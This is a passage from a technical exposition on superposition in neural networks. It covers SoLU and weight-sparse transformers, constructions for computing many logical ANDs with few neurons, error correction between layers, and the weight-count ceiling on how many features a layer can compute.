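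Shi and colleagues therefore look for evidence of superposition by checking whether recoverable features outnumber neurons, rather than by collecting neuron labels.

### What dedicated neurons cost

When each feature has its own neuron, features don't interfere with each other, however many are active, and reading a feature takes only one number, its neuron's activation. A researcher could list the layer's features by listing its neurons.

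A million features need a million neurons if each feature has its own. Random directions needed only about 15,300 neurons in the earlier example, with 100 active features and a read-out error of 0.5. If the layer receives 1,000 numbers, dedicated neurons need a billion incoming weights, while random directions need about 15 million. At a read-out error of 0.05, however, dedicated neurons need the smaller layer, because random directions then require more than one neuron per feature.

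Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation wide layers need by randomly removing connections before training. Removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that an ordinary layer performed better with the same computation.

### An activation function that discourages sharing

Another approach is to keep the width and penalise features that involve many neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the activation function in the MLP layers of language models with

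SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the weight. SoLU then multiplies each number by its weight. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) are equally long, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature therefore keeps nearly all its strength when it is concentrated on one neuron, but only a quarter when it is spread evenly over four.

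On its own, this change made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller, as we would expect if superposition had been helping the model. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size, restored the lost performance. With both changes, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones no more than 5% larger or smaller.

To see whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, some of the researchers read text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each of 60 neurons from each model and marked a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons,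 which could easily be chance.

Even the larger gain is weaker evidence than it looks. The LayerNorm enlarges outputs that SoLU has shrunk, so features spread over many neurons may still be present as small activations that the test ignored. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this and say SoLU may make some features easier to interpret by hiding others. They later became more pessimistic about the test, because a neuron that responds strongly to one feature may respond weakly to several others, as the shared neurons in the absolute-value networks did.

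### Training with few connections

The most thorough recent attempt restricts the weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, and allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

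When a neuron has only a few connections, spreading a feature over many neurons uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere. The restriction also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights non-zero. Training selects the connections here by starting from a full set and gradually removing weights, whereas Jermyn and colleagues used fixed random connections. That may partly explain why this attempt went better, though the tasks also differ.

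Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, replacing everything else with its average activation. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding parts of an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The part for quotation marks needed only nine connections, and included one neuron that detected quotation marks and another that distinguished the two types.

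Dedicated neurons were common but not universal. Gao and colleagues checked whether the components they had interpreted kept the same meaning across the whole training set, and only some were exactly monosemantic. They had also chosen the three tasks they studied by hand because the tasks seemed simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds broader evidence, finding that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

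Width helped here too, as larger models with the same number of non-zero weights had both a lower loss and smaller task circuits. But removing more weights from a model of a given size made it less capable, and Gao and colleagues had not scaled past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have therefore begun training sparse models to imitate the internal activations of existing dense models, but their results so far are preliminary.

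## How a layer can compute more features than it has neurons

When every feature has its own neuron, computing with features is easy. To detect a question about a cat, a neuron in the next layer can connect to the "question" and "cat" neurons and respond only when both are active. Features in superposition are harder to combine, even when they are easy to store and read.

In the earlier example of a million features in 15,300 neurons, each feature has its own probe vector. But a neuron in the next layer computes only one weighted sum, so a next layer of the same width computes only 15,300 sums. If each sum read a single feature, the network could use less than 2% of the features it had stored. The toy models avoided this problem because their last layer had an output for every feature. A network that keeps its features in superposition from one layer to the next has no such layer, so each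 of its neurons must respond to a mixture of many features, and later layers must recover the new features from the neurons' joint output.

### Combining pairs of features

Research on this problem mostly uses features that are either off (0) or on (1), and the task of computing their logical AND. The AND of x₁ and x₂, written x₁∧x₂, is 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. One neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes it:

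ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁∧x₂

The sum inside the brackets is −1 when neither feature is active, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0.

A weighted sum can't compute the AND of two features x₁ and x₂ without an activation function, so a network needs neurons to compute it. Once the network has the AND, it can compute every other yes/no combination of the two features with a weighted sum. For example, "at least one of the two" is x₁ + x₂ − x₁∧x₂, and "exactly one of the two" is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁∧x₂).

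With one neuron per AND, computing the AND of every pair of features takes 499,500 neurons for a thousand features and about 500 billion for a million. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) asks how few neurons can compute all the pairwise ANDs at once, a task it calls universal AND. It counts an AND as computed if some probe vector recovers it from the neurons' outputs to within ε on every input with at most k active features.

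### Neurons that watch random subsets

Suppose first that each input feature has its own neuron in the previous layer. In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each neuron in the new layer connects to each input with probability p, always with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. It therefore outputs the number of active features among its connected inputs minus one, or 0 if none is active. To read x₁∧x₂, we average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both feature 1 and feature 2.

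If only features 1 and 2 are active, each of these neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1. If only features 1 and 3 are active, the average should be 0 but is about p, because a fraction p of the neurons also receive feature 3 and output 1. If only features 3 and 4 are active, only the neurons that also receive both of them respond, so the average is about p². If features 1, 2 and 3 are all active, the average is about 1 + p.

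Each additional active feature thus causes an error of up to about p, which favours a small p. But a pair has only about dp² neurons that watch both its features. If that number is too small, some third feature will by chance be in most of their subsets, and it will then look like the missing half of the pair. Hänni and colleagues choose p = (log m)²/√d, which gives each pair about (log m)⁴ neurons. The error is then on the order of

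- k³(log m)⁴/d when neither feature of the pair is active, and
- k²(log m)²/√d when at least one of them is.

They conclude that for a fixed k, a width on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² is enough. This growth is called polylogarithmic because the width grows as a power of log m. The number of ANDs grows much faster, as m²/2. The two error terms alone would require a width on the order of only (log m)⁴/ε², so the eighth power is higher than they need.

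(ln m)⁸ is also large at realistic sizes. If we set ε and the unspecified constant to 1, it drops below m²/2 only near m = 10,000, where both are about 50 million. For a million features, it is 1.3 billion neurons.

The construction needs far fewer neurons than this formula suggests. Suppose there are a million features, at most three are active, and each neuron is connected to each feature with probability 0.11. The AND of every pair can be read to within 0.5 if, for any third feature, fewer than a quarter of the neurons connected to both features in the pair are also connected to the third. For a given pair and third feature, the Chernoff bound, which is tighter here than Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability that this condition fails to exp(−d/1,117), where d is the number of neurons. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose a pair and a third feature. With 46,300 neurons, the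 failure probabilities add up to less than one half, so some choice of connections works for all of them.

A layer of 46,300 neurons can compute 500 billion ANDs. Each neuron takes input from about 110,000 features, and about 560 neurons take input from both features in any given pair. When one feature of the pair is active along with two features outside it, the computed value of the pair's AND is typically 0.22, well below the value of 1 that indicates both features are active.

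This has two limits. The million inputs still take up a million neurons in the previous layer. Also, although a probe exists for each of the 500 billion ANDs, a next layer of 46,300 neurons can take only 46,300 readings, so the same problem recurs.

Hänni and colleagues extend the same method to the AND of n features by changing the bias from −1 to −(n − 1) and connecting each neuron to more inputs, so that enough neurons receive all n features. Weighted sums of such ANDs give any yes/no function of a few features. For example, "A and (B or C)" equals A∧B + A∧C − A∧B∧C. One layer can therefore replace several layers of logic, but the number of features in each AND can grow quickly with the number of layers replaced. A circuit with ten levels of two-input gates may need ANDs of up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features, so long calculations still need many layers.

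### When the inputs are in superposition too

Now suppose that the previous layer holds its features in superposition. A neuron can still add up the readings of a subset of features if its weights are the sum of their probe vectors, because adding up the probes first gives the same result as adding up their readings. But each reading now contains some interference, and the neuron adds up the interference from every feature in the subset, including the inactive ones.

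With the numbers above, three active features in 46,300 dimensions shift the reading of an inactive feature by about √(3/46,300), or 0.008. That error is harmless for one feature, but a neuron that takes input from 110,000 features adds up 110,000 such errors. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and the total is about 0.008 × √110,000 = 2.7. With an error that large, the neuron can't distinguish one active feature from two, as it has to.

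A smaller p would reduce the noise, but every pair still needs neurons that watch both its features, so p can't fall much below 1/√d. Each neuron therefore watches at least about m/√d features. Each reading has an error of about 1/√d for a fixed k, and the total noise is about

√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4)

This stays small only if d is at least on the order of m^(2/3). The number of features can then grow as d^1.5, which is faster than the number of neurons.

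Hänni and colleagues give two widths for this case, √m neurons (ignoring logarithmic factors) in a theorem in the main text and m^(2/3) in the abstract. In the appendix, they derive √m in one sentence from a more general theorem, without showing how it follows. The noise estimate above supports m^(2/3) for neurons that each read a subset of the features. The smaller width may still be right for a single layer, since another of their theorems, on layers with random weights, would allow √m or even fewer neurons. But this is a workshop paper with an unfinished appendix, where one proof still contains a reminder to check a bound.

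### Correcting errors between layers

In a multilayer network, each layer starts with the errors of the one before it. If every layer doubled the error, an error of 0.02 would exceed 0.5 after five layers, and the network's outputs could no longer distinguish active features from inactive ones.

The obvious remedy, rounding each feature separately to 0 or 1 after each layer, would take at least one neuron per feature because rounding is non-linear. Hänni and colleagues found a way to round the neurons' outputs instead.

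In this construction, an error-correction layer follows each layer of ANDs. It gives each feature a new code, a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, each with a random sign. An active feature adds 1 or −1 to every neuron in its code. Without interference, each neuron would therefore receive a whole number, usually 0 because few features are active. With interference, it might receive 0.9 instead of 1, or −0.1 instead of 0. A staircase-shaped function built from eight ReLUs then rounds each value to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. The rounding is exact whenever the value is off by less than 1/3.

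After rounding, the layer contains the sum of the active features' codes and none of the earlier interference. The codes overlap a little, so reading a feature still gives an error of about √(k/d), but this error is the same after every correction, regardless of the number of earlier layers. The method fails in a neuron where three or more active features add the same sign, because the staircase stops at 2, but such collisions are rare when k is small.

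The interference at each neuron must stay below 1/3 for this to work, which limits the number of features. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and four active features. Each code has 50 neurons, so each neuron belongs to the codes of one feature in 200. With a million features, each neuron adds up readings of 5,000 features. Each reading is off by about 0.02, so the total interference is about 0.02 × √5,000 = 1.4, far too much to round away. With 10,000 features, the interference is about 0.14, and about 2% of the neurons are off by more than 1/3.

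For a fixed k, the noise is again proportional to √m/d^(3/4), which leads to the main result of Hänni and colleagues for deep networks, that m can grow as d^1.5. A network whose width is on the order of m^(2/3) × k², times logarithmic factors, can compute any circuit with m gates per level, as long as at most k features are active at every level. It needs two layers per level of the circuit, one for the ANDs and one for the correction, and it may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. The d^1.5 figure is only a growth rate. It equals a million for 10,000 neurons, but the layer in the example already makes some mistakes with 10,000 features.

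If real networks correct errors in this way, a small change to an activation vector should have almost no effect on the output, because a later layer would round it away. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 that found plateaus, regions around activation vectors where the output hardly changes, but they call it weak evidence. They also acknowledge that the theory's assumptions may not hold for real features, which may have more than two values and may not be mostly sparse.

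### Compressing and decompressing

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) describes a network that computes m′ chosen ANDs with only on the order of √m′ × log m′ neurons, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. Unlike universal AND, the task fixes in advance which pairs the network must combine.

The design starts by assigning each feature a random set of about log m neurons. An active feature adds 1 to each neuron in its set, a step Adler and Shavit call compression. Decompression estimates each feature's value by averaging the neurons in its set. The estimate is about 1 for an active feature and slightly above 0 for an inactive feature whose set shares a neuron with an active feature's set.

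A layer of d neurons cannot hold all m estimates, so the network never computes them. Decompression is linear, so if another linear step follows, such as compressing the features again with different codes, the two weight matrices can be multiplied in advance to give a single d × d matrix. The running network uses only this matrix, and its ReLUs act only on compressed values.

Even the trivial task of moving features around, so that each takes over the code of another, shows how wide the layer must be. Adler and Shavit call this task neural permutation, and it takes one decompression and one compression. For m = 1,000,000 features, √m × ln m is 13,800 neurons, and each code uses about 14 of them. Two active features occupy about 28 neurons. An inactive feature's code includes one of these with a probability of about 2.8%, and the feature is then read as 1/14 instead of 0. A neuron in the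 next layer belongs to the codes of about 1,000 features. About 28 of them have a false reading of 1/14, which adds up to an error of 2.

That error is too large, but it falls quickly as the layer gets wider. Doubling the number of neurons halves both the number of features each neuron adds up and the chance that a given feature has a false reading, so the error is proportional to 1/d². With three times as many neurons, about 41,000, the average error drops to 0.22, which is small enough for a threshold to remove. Guaranteeing this for every neuron requires a somewhat wider layer. Because the error falls as 1/d², the number of features can grow almost as fast as d².

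### A code for each output

To compute ANDs, Adler and Shavit give each output a random set of neurons, and both of its inputs write to that set. If every input belongs to only one AND, the calculation has four steps:

1. Decompress the input features.
2. Add each input's value to all the neurons in its output's code, subtract 1 from every neuron, and apply a ReLU.
3. For each output, average the neurons in its code.
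4. Compress the averages with new codes and apply a threshold.

The first two steps need only one table of weights, and so do the last two.

Suppose x₁∧x₂ uses neurons 1, 2 and 3, and x₃∧x₄ uses neurons 3, 5 and 6. The codes share neuron 3. This table shows what the neurons output after the second step, and the averages from the third:

| Active inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neurons 5 and 6 | Average for x₁∧x₂ | Average for x₃∧x₄ |
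|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

With x₁ and x₃ active, neither AND is true. Neurons 1 and 2 each receive 1 from x₁, neurons 5 and 6 each receive 1 from x₃, and the bias cancels these inputs. Only neuron 3 receives both inputs, so it is the only one that fires. Each average is 1/3, and a threshold at one half sets both to 0.

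Two ReLU steps can approximate this threshold. They turn values up to 1/4 into 0 and values of 3/4 or more into 1, and push values in between away from 1/2. The value 1/3 becomes 1/6 the first time they are applied and 0 the second. With realistic codes of 14 neurons, one shared neuron would produce an average of only 1/14.

The third row shows a failure. Three inputs are active, neuron 3 outputs 2, and the output for x₃∧x₄ is 2/3 when it should be 0, because x₄ is off. Capping each neuron's output at 1 would fix this case, but more active inputs also cause problems elsewhere in the design.

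The threshold makes the outputs exactly 0 or 1, so no error passes to the next layer, and one can stack any number of such layers. Because the codes are random, a layer might make mistakes, so Adler and Shavit test each new layer on every pair of active inputs and draw new codes if it fails. The finished network makes no errors on inputs with at most two active features.

### Inputs that many outputs share

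An input usually takes part in more than one AND, and it must write to the codes of all of them. Suppose a network computes a million ANDs with 13,800 neurons and 14 neurons per code. An input used by 31 outputs writes to about 430 neurons. Two such inputs share about 14 neurons by chance, as many as in one output's code, and these neurons fire whenever both inputs are active. This is tolerable because the 14 neurons are scattered over many different codes. But two inputs with 300 outputs each would share over 900 neurons, and many outputs would get false readings.

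The method therefore works only for inputs with at most about m′^(1/4) outputs, which is 31 here. Adler and Shavit call these inputs light and all others heavy. They think most inputs in practice are light.

For an AND of two heavy inputs, they use the idea of Hänni and colleagues. Each heavy input gets one random code, which is the same for every output that uses it. In the example, each code includes one neuron in 32, so two codes share about 14 neurons, and these serve as the code for the pair's AND. Codes this dense would cause too much noise if every input had one, but there can be at most about 63,000 heavy inputs, because a million ANDs have only two million places for inputs and each heavy input fills at least 32 of them.

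ANDs of a heavy and a light input are the hardest case. The heavy input gets a random code, and each light input writes only to neurons in the codes of its heavy partners. This fails for an input with more than √m′ outputs, here 1,000, because too many light inputs would write to its code. Adler and Shavit handle these "super heavy" inputs in a separate part of the layer, where each has its own neurons for its incoming value. Two super heavy inputs active together would produce many false signals in this part, so one extra neuron detects this and shuts the whole part down through a large negative weight. The layer still computes the AND of those two inputs, in the part for pairs of heavy inputs.

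### The cost of more active inputs

The shutdown is safe only if no third input is active. If a light input is active alongside two super heavy ones, the shutdown would also erase the ANDs that combine the light input with either of them.

Adler and Shavit solve this by building two copies of the network and assigning each input to one of them at random. If three inputs are active, the chance that a particular two end up in the same copy without the third is 1/4. They repeat the random assignment with enough pairs of copies that any two active inputs share at least one copy with no other active input. Any copy with more than two active inputs outputs 0, and the network adds up the remaining results and limits the sum to 1.

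With k active inputs, the chance of isolating a particular pair falls to 1/2^(k−1), so the number of copies has to grow exponentially with k. The width increases by a factor on the order of k × 2^k × log m.

This growth quickly cancels the reduction in neurons. For a million ANDs and two active inputs, √m′ × ln m′ is 72 times smaller than a million, but for three active inputs, the extra factor is already 331. If every unspecified constant is 1 and there are as many inputs as outputs, the design uses fewer neurons than one per AND only above about 60 million ANDs. With ten active inputs, that threshold rises to about 100 trillion. Different constants could change these figures a lot in either direction, but the growth would still be exponential.

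The width in Hänni and colleagues' theorem grows only as k², so their method should need fewer neurons when many features are active, even though the width grows faster with the number of features. Adler and Shavit list the exponential dependence on the number of active features as a limitation of their work, but nothing suggests that it is unavoidable. The next section shows that the √m′ part of Adler and Shavit's width can hardly be improved, at least when few inputs are active.

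Both designs use weights chosen by hand, and training may find other solutions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a different kind of circuit, with dense connections, in a small network trained on universal AND.

### Packing small networks into a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel (*Circuits in Superposition*, 2024) extended the approach from logic gates to whole small networks, which they packed into one large network. Each small network might do its own task, such as recalling one kind of fact, and only a few would be active on any input.

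They concluded that the number of small networks that fit in a large one depends on the total number of weights, not neurons. Suppose the large network has 10,000 neurons per layer and each small one has ten. If every small network needed its own neurons, 1,000 of them would fit. But the large network has 100 million weights between two neighbouring layers, and each small network has only 100, so up to a million would fit if the limit is the number of weights.

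This argument requires the noise to stay small, but the original post miscalculated how it grows in networks with several layers. A reader commented that they found the same noise as Bushnaq and Mendel for a single layer, but that it grew too much from layer to layer. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) confirmed that the errors "blow up too much over multiple layers" and modified the construction to fix the problem. The errors grow because a small network that should be idle receives interference from the active ones and, if it responds, adds more interference to the next layer. The same problem led to error correction in the work on logic gates.

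Other constructions may avoid noise altogether. A comment under a later forum post, *Ping pong computation in superposition*, describes the post's method as noise-free and based on a different principle from earlier methods.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the modified construction directly, using a network with hand-set weights that contains many small circuits. Each circuit rotates a point in a plane if a certain condition holds. A commenter on the post wrote that the framework works when T × (w/d)² is below about 0.004, where T is the number of small circuits, w is their width and d is the width of the large network. The commenter added that this leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

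If each small network had its own neurons, d/w of them would fit in the large network, where d is the width of the large network and w is the width of each small one. The tested limit is 0.004 × (d/w)², which is higher only if the large network is more than 250 times as wide as the small ones. In the example with 10,000 and ten neurons, d/w is 1,000, so about 4,000 small networks would fit. That is four times as many as with separate neurons, but far fewer than the million that counting weights alone would allow.

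## How the number of weights limits the features a network can compute

Both designs in the previous section compute many ANDs with few neurons, but they need far more neurons than storage does. Adler and Shavit prove that no design can close this gap. A network's weights must contain the information about which features to compute, and the weights of a layer of d neurons can hold only a limited amount of it.

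### Counting the possible settings

Four yes/no inputs form six pairs, and each pair has its own AND, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered lists of two different ANDs. Suppose we want one network that can compute any of these lists, depending on how we set its weights. If the weights hold four bits in total, the network has only 16 settings. Each setting computes at most one list, so at least 14 lists have no setting that computes them. The weights need at least five bits, which give 32 settings.

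With m inputs there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Writing N for this number, the number of ordered lists of m′ different ANDs is

N! / (m′! (N − m′)!) × m′!

The fraction counts the ways to choose the pairs, and the last factor counts the ways to order them. The number of bits in the weights must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the whole expression. The orderings alone require log₂(m′!) bits, which is about m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44m′. A network that can compute any list of m′ ANDs therefore needs Ω(m′ log m′) bits of weights, however many inputs it has.

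Adler and Shavit present the proof as a way of sending messages. Alice and Bob agree on a codebook that matches every possible message with a list of ANDs. To send a message, Alice looks up its list and sends Bob only the weights that compute it. Bob loads the weights into his own copy of the network, tries every input, works out the list from the outputs and looks up the message. If the weights usually took fewer bits than the message, Alice and Bob could compress any message, which is impossible. The weights for a few lists may take fewer bits, but fewer than one list in a thousand can save more than ten bits.

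This argument holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, and even for machines that are not neural networks, because it does not depend on how the network works.

### The quadratic ceiling

If a layer of d neurons holds the inputs in superposition and another layer of d neurons holds the outputs, the weights between them form a d × d table. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network's total memory is proportional to d². Since it needs Ω(m′ log m′) bits,

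d = Ω(√(m′ log m′))

Solving for m′ shows that d neurons can compute at most O(d²/log d) features.

For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 table with 8 bits per weight holds 8 million bits. With 200,000 inputs, there are about 20 billion pairs, and specifying one pair takes 34.2 bits, so the table can specify at most about 234,000 arbitrary ANDs. Storing the weights at 16 bits or adding a second table would double this number. With 10,000 neurons, the limit rises to about 23 million, or 2,300 ANDs per neuron instead of 234.

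The limit on how many features a layer can compute is well over one per neuron, but the same layer can store far more. With 31 groups of 31 neurons and polynomials of degree at most 7, the polynomial code described earlier stores 31⁸ features, or about 853 billion, on 961 neurons. When two features are active, the readout for an inactive feature is at most 14/31, which is below a threshold of one half. The code stores more than three million times as many features as the layer can compute from an arbitrary list.

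The difference grows with the width, because d neurons can represent up to 2^O(d) features. According to Adler and Shavit, no earlier evidence suggested that the number of features a network computes had to be less than exponential in the number of neurons.

Adler and Shavit's own design uses √m′ × log m′ neurons, only √(log m′) times the lower bound. The difference may be larger at practical sizes. If every unspecified constant is 1, the design computes about 11,500 ANDs with 1,000 neurons, a twentieth of the ceiling. It isn't known whether a better design or a better proof would close this gap.

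A network needs most of its weights to send each result to the right place. The neural permutation task from the previous section involves no logic, but there are m! ways to rearrange m features, so a network that can perform any of them needs log₂(m!) bits of weights. For a million features that is 18.5 million bits, or at least 1,520 neurons with one square table of 8-bit weights. Computing a million arbitrary ANDs of a million inputs takes 38.9 million bits, or at least 2,200 neurons.

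The same calculation limits how far one can compress a network. A 1,000 × 1,000 table needs all the bits in its weights to be able to compute any list of 234,000 ANDs. Rounding the weights from 8 bits to 4 halves the maximum to 117,000, so for most lists of 234,000, the table would compute some of the ANDs incorrectly. The same limit applies to removing connections and to training a smaller network to imitate the larger one.

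### Networks that make mistakes

The limit is more useful if it also covers networks that are sometimes wrong, as real ones are. If the errors are random and each output is right more than half the time, Bob can run the network repeatedly and take the most common answer. Errors that always occur on the same inputs are harder to handle.

With 234,000 ANDs on 200,000 inputs, only about one in 85,000 pairs of inputs makes any of the ANDs true. A network that always outputs 0 would therefore be right on more than 99.99% of inputs with two active features, without needing any information about the list. To rule this out, Adler and Shavit fix the m′ pairs in advance, vary only their order, and test the network on m′ inputs, each activating exactly one pair. A correct network turns on one output for each of these inputs, and the order of the pairs determines which output it is.

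Suppose the network is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. If two lists differ on only a few inputs, Bob may be unable to tell which one Alice meant. Alice and Bob therefore use a smaller codebook, in which any two lists differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, as in an error-correcting code. The network's outputs then differ from the intended list on at most a fraction ε of the inputs and from every other list on more than that, so Bob can recover the intended list by picking the closest one.

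To build the codebook, Alice and Bob pick any ordering, cross out all the orderings too similar to it, and repeat with those that remain. The finished codebook contains at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orderings, so the weights still need Ω(m′ log m′) bits for any fixed ε below one half.

If the network may be wrong on 10% of the test inputs, this version of the argument gives a ceiling of about 576,000 ANDs for the 1,000 × 1,000 table. Most of the increase from 234,000 comes from counting only the orderings and ignoring the choice of pairs, which would raise the ceiling to about 461,000 even if no errors were allowed.

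### Why all pairs need less information than some pairs

The universal AND seems to exceed this limit. In the previous section's example, 46,300 neurons were enough to read off the AND of each of the 500 billion pairs of a million inputs, although 46,300² is only about 2.1 billion.

There is no contradiction, because computing the AND of every pair is a single task. When m′ equals the number of pairs, there is only one way to choose them, and each AND can be identified by its two inputs, so their order doesn't need to be specified. The weights therefore don't have to record any choice, and a few lines of code with a fixed random-number generator can describe all of them.

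That example also has far more weights than a square table. Each of its million inputs has its own neuron, so there are 46,300 × 1,000,000 connections. If every output also has its own neuron, the number of weights is proportional to d(m + m′), and counting bits the same way shows only that the middle needs Ω(log m′) neurons. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier method of this kind uses fewer neurons than their bound would allow if the inputs and outputs were in superposition.

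The network must again choose among the ANDs once another layer uses them. That layer's weights must specify which ANDs each neuron combines, which takes about 39 bits per AND. A next layer of 46,300 neurons with 8-bit weights could specify at most about 440 million ANDs, fewer than one in a thousand of those that probes can read.

### Random layers and readable features

Even in an untrained network, probes can read the AND of every pair of inputs. Hänni and colleagues prove that such probes exist with high probability if a layer's weights are random draws from a normal distribution and its biases are zero. The number of neurons required is on the order of 1/ε² times powers of log m, for a fixed number of active features.

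The probe for x₁∧x₂ depends only on the signs of the neurons' weights. Each neuron has one random weight for feature 1 and another for feature 2. The probe adds the neuron's output if the two weights have the same sign and subtracts it otherwise, then rescales the total.

If both features are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. The first group of neurons therefore has larger outputs on average after the ReLU. If feature 2 is inactive, its weight has no effect on the outputs, so the two groups have the same average. For weights with a standard deviation of 1, and a probe scaled to read 1 when only features 1 and 2 are active, the averages are as follows:

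| Active features | Average output, same signs | Average output, opposite signs | Reading of x₁∧x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

A finite layer deviates from these averages by chance. With 10,000 neurons and two active features, the reading of a false AND is typically off by about 0.04.

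In the last row, with ten active features, the same probe reads only 0.36 for a true AND, because each extra active feature adds noise that makes the difference between the groups smaller. The short statement of the theorem allows any number of active features up to a limit, but the detailed version in the appendix assumes that all activation vectors have roughly the same length. To remove this assumption, Hänni and colleagues put two extra layers in front that add a random vector of the right size to each activation vector.

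The result also holds when the inputs are in superposition. The number of inputs can then grow as any fixed power of d, so the number of readable ANDs can grow much faster than d². In this case, probes can also read XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Whether the random layer has *computed* all these ANDs depends on what "computed" means. The layer contributes the non-linear step that every AND requires, but no part of the network depends on any particular AND, and nobody chose the weights to produce it. If a feature counted as computed whenever it could be read from the layer, an untrained layer would compute hundreds of billions of features, and counting them would show nothing about what a network has learned.

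It therefore seems better to say that a network computes a feature only if it produces the feature for its later weights to use. The quadratic ceiling limits how many features a network can compute in this sense, when they form an arbitrary list with an assigned place for each, but not how many an outside observer could read with a suitable probe. Hänni and colleagues likewise expect that a network can store and compute with around d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

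They also warn, based on their theorem, that a successful probe shows that information is available but is only weak evidence that the model uses it. They suggest that this could explain why Marks found that probes could read XORs of arbitrary concepts from language models. They give the same warning about directions that explain a large share of the variance and about the features that sparse autoencoders find.

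### What the ceiling does not cover

The sharpest version of the bound requires each AND to appear at a particular output. If only the set of ANDs matters, the factor m′! disappears from the count, and the ceiling for the 1,000 × 1,000 table rises from 234,000 to about 476,000. The number of bits needed is then at least

m′ log₂(N/m′)

where N is again the number of pairs. This is still on the order of m′ log m when the list covers only a small part of the pairs. When it covers a fixed fraction of them, such as half, the requirement falls to a constant number of bits per AND. With errors on up to one eighth of the test inputs, Adler and Shavit prove only Ω(m′) bits, which gives a ceiling of O(d²) instead of O(d²/log d).

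A larger gap between the theorem and real networks is that the theorem concerns arbitrary lists of features, while useful features probably follow patterns. A pattern can take much less information to specify than a list of unrelated items, and the universal AND is the extreme case. A trained network could therefore exceed the ceiling if its features were regular enough, but the theorem doesn't establish how regular they are.

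It also describes what an architecture can compute across all settings of its weights, whereas a trained model has only one setting. Adler and Shavit sketch a way to apply the argument to language models. If training on differently shuffled copies of a text of r words always produced substantially different functions, the model would need Ω(r log r) bits of weights. They don't prove the premise, and it can't hold for every text, because a long enough text has more possible orderings than a model of fixed size has settings. Models trained on different random shuffles might also learn much the same thing, which is how common each word is.

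All the features in these results are either on or off, and the matching design works well only when very few input features are active. The second restriction affects the design more than the upper bound. The proof of the bound already applies when at most two input features are active, and a network that must also handle ten active features has a harder task, so the bound applies to it too. It is unknown how close any design can come to the bound with ten active features.

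### Superposition without sparsity

All these designs assume sparse inputs. Adler and Shavit report a remark by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams that suggests a single layer needs this assumption. A layer that could compute m′ ANDs on every input, sparse or not, with a number of neurons that grows more slowly than m′/log m′ would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. For a million ANDs, m′/ln m′ is about 72,000, so a layer with that many neurons would use only modest superposition compared with what sparse inputs allow.

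The conjecture concerns two collections of n lists, where each list is made up of D zeros and ones. The problem is to determine whether some list in the first collection and some list in the second never have a 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about n² comparisons. The conjecture is that no method is substantially faster, for instance taking n^1.99 steps, once D is a large enough multiple of log n.

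Joining a list u from the first collection to a list v from the second gives 2·D input features. The lists have no 1 in common exactly when all D of the ANDs u₁∧v₁, u₂∧v₂ and so on are 0. If d ReLU neurons were enough to produce all these ANDs exactly as weighted sums, the number of shared 1s would also be a weighted sum of those d neurons.

Each neuron's input is the sum of a number that depends only on u and a number that depends only on v, with the bias included in either one. Whether the neuron is active therefore depends on a comparison between two numbers, one calculated from u and the other from v. For any pattern of active neurons, the number of shared 1s also splits into a part from u and a part from v, so checking whether it is zero takes one more comparison.

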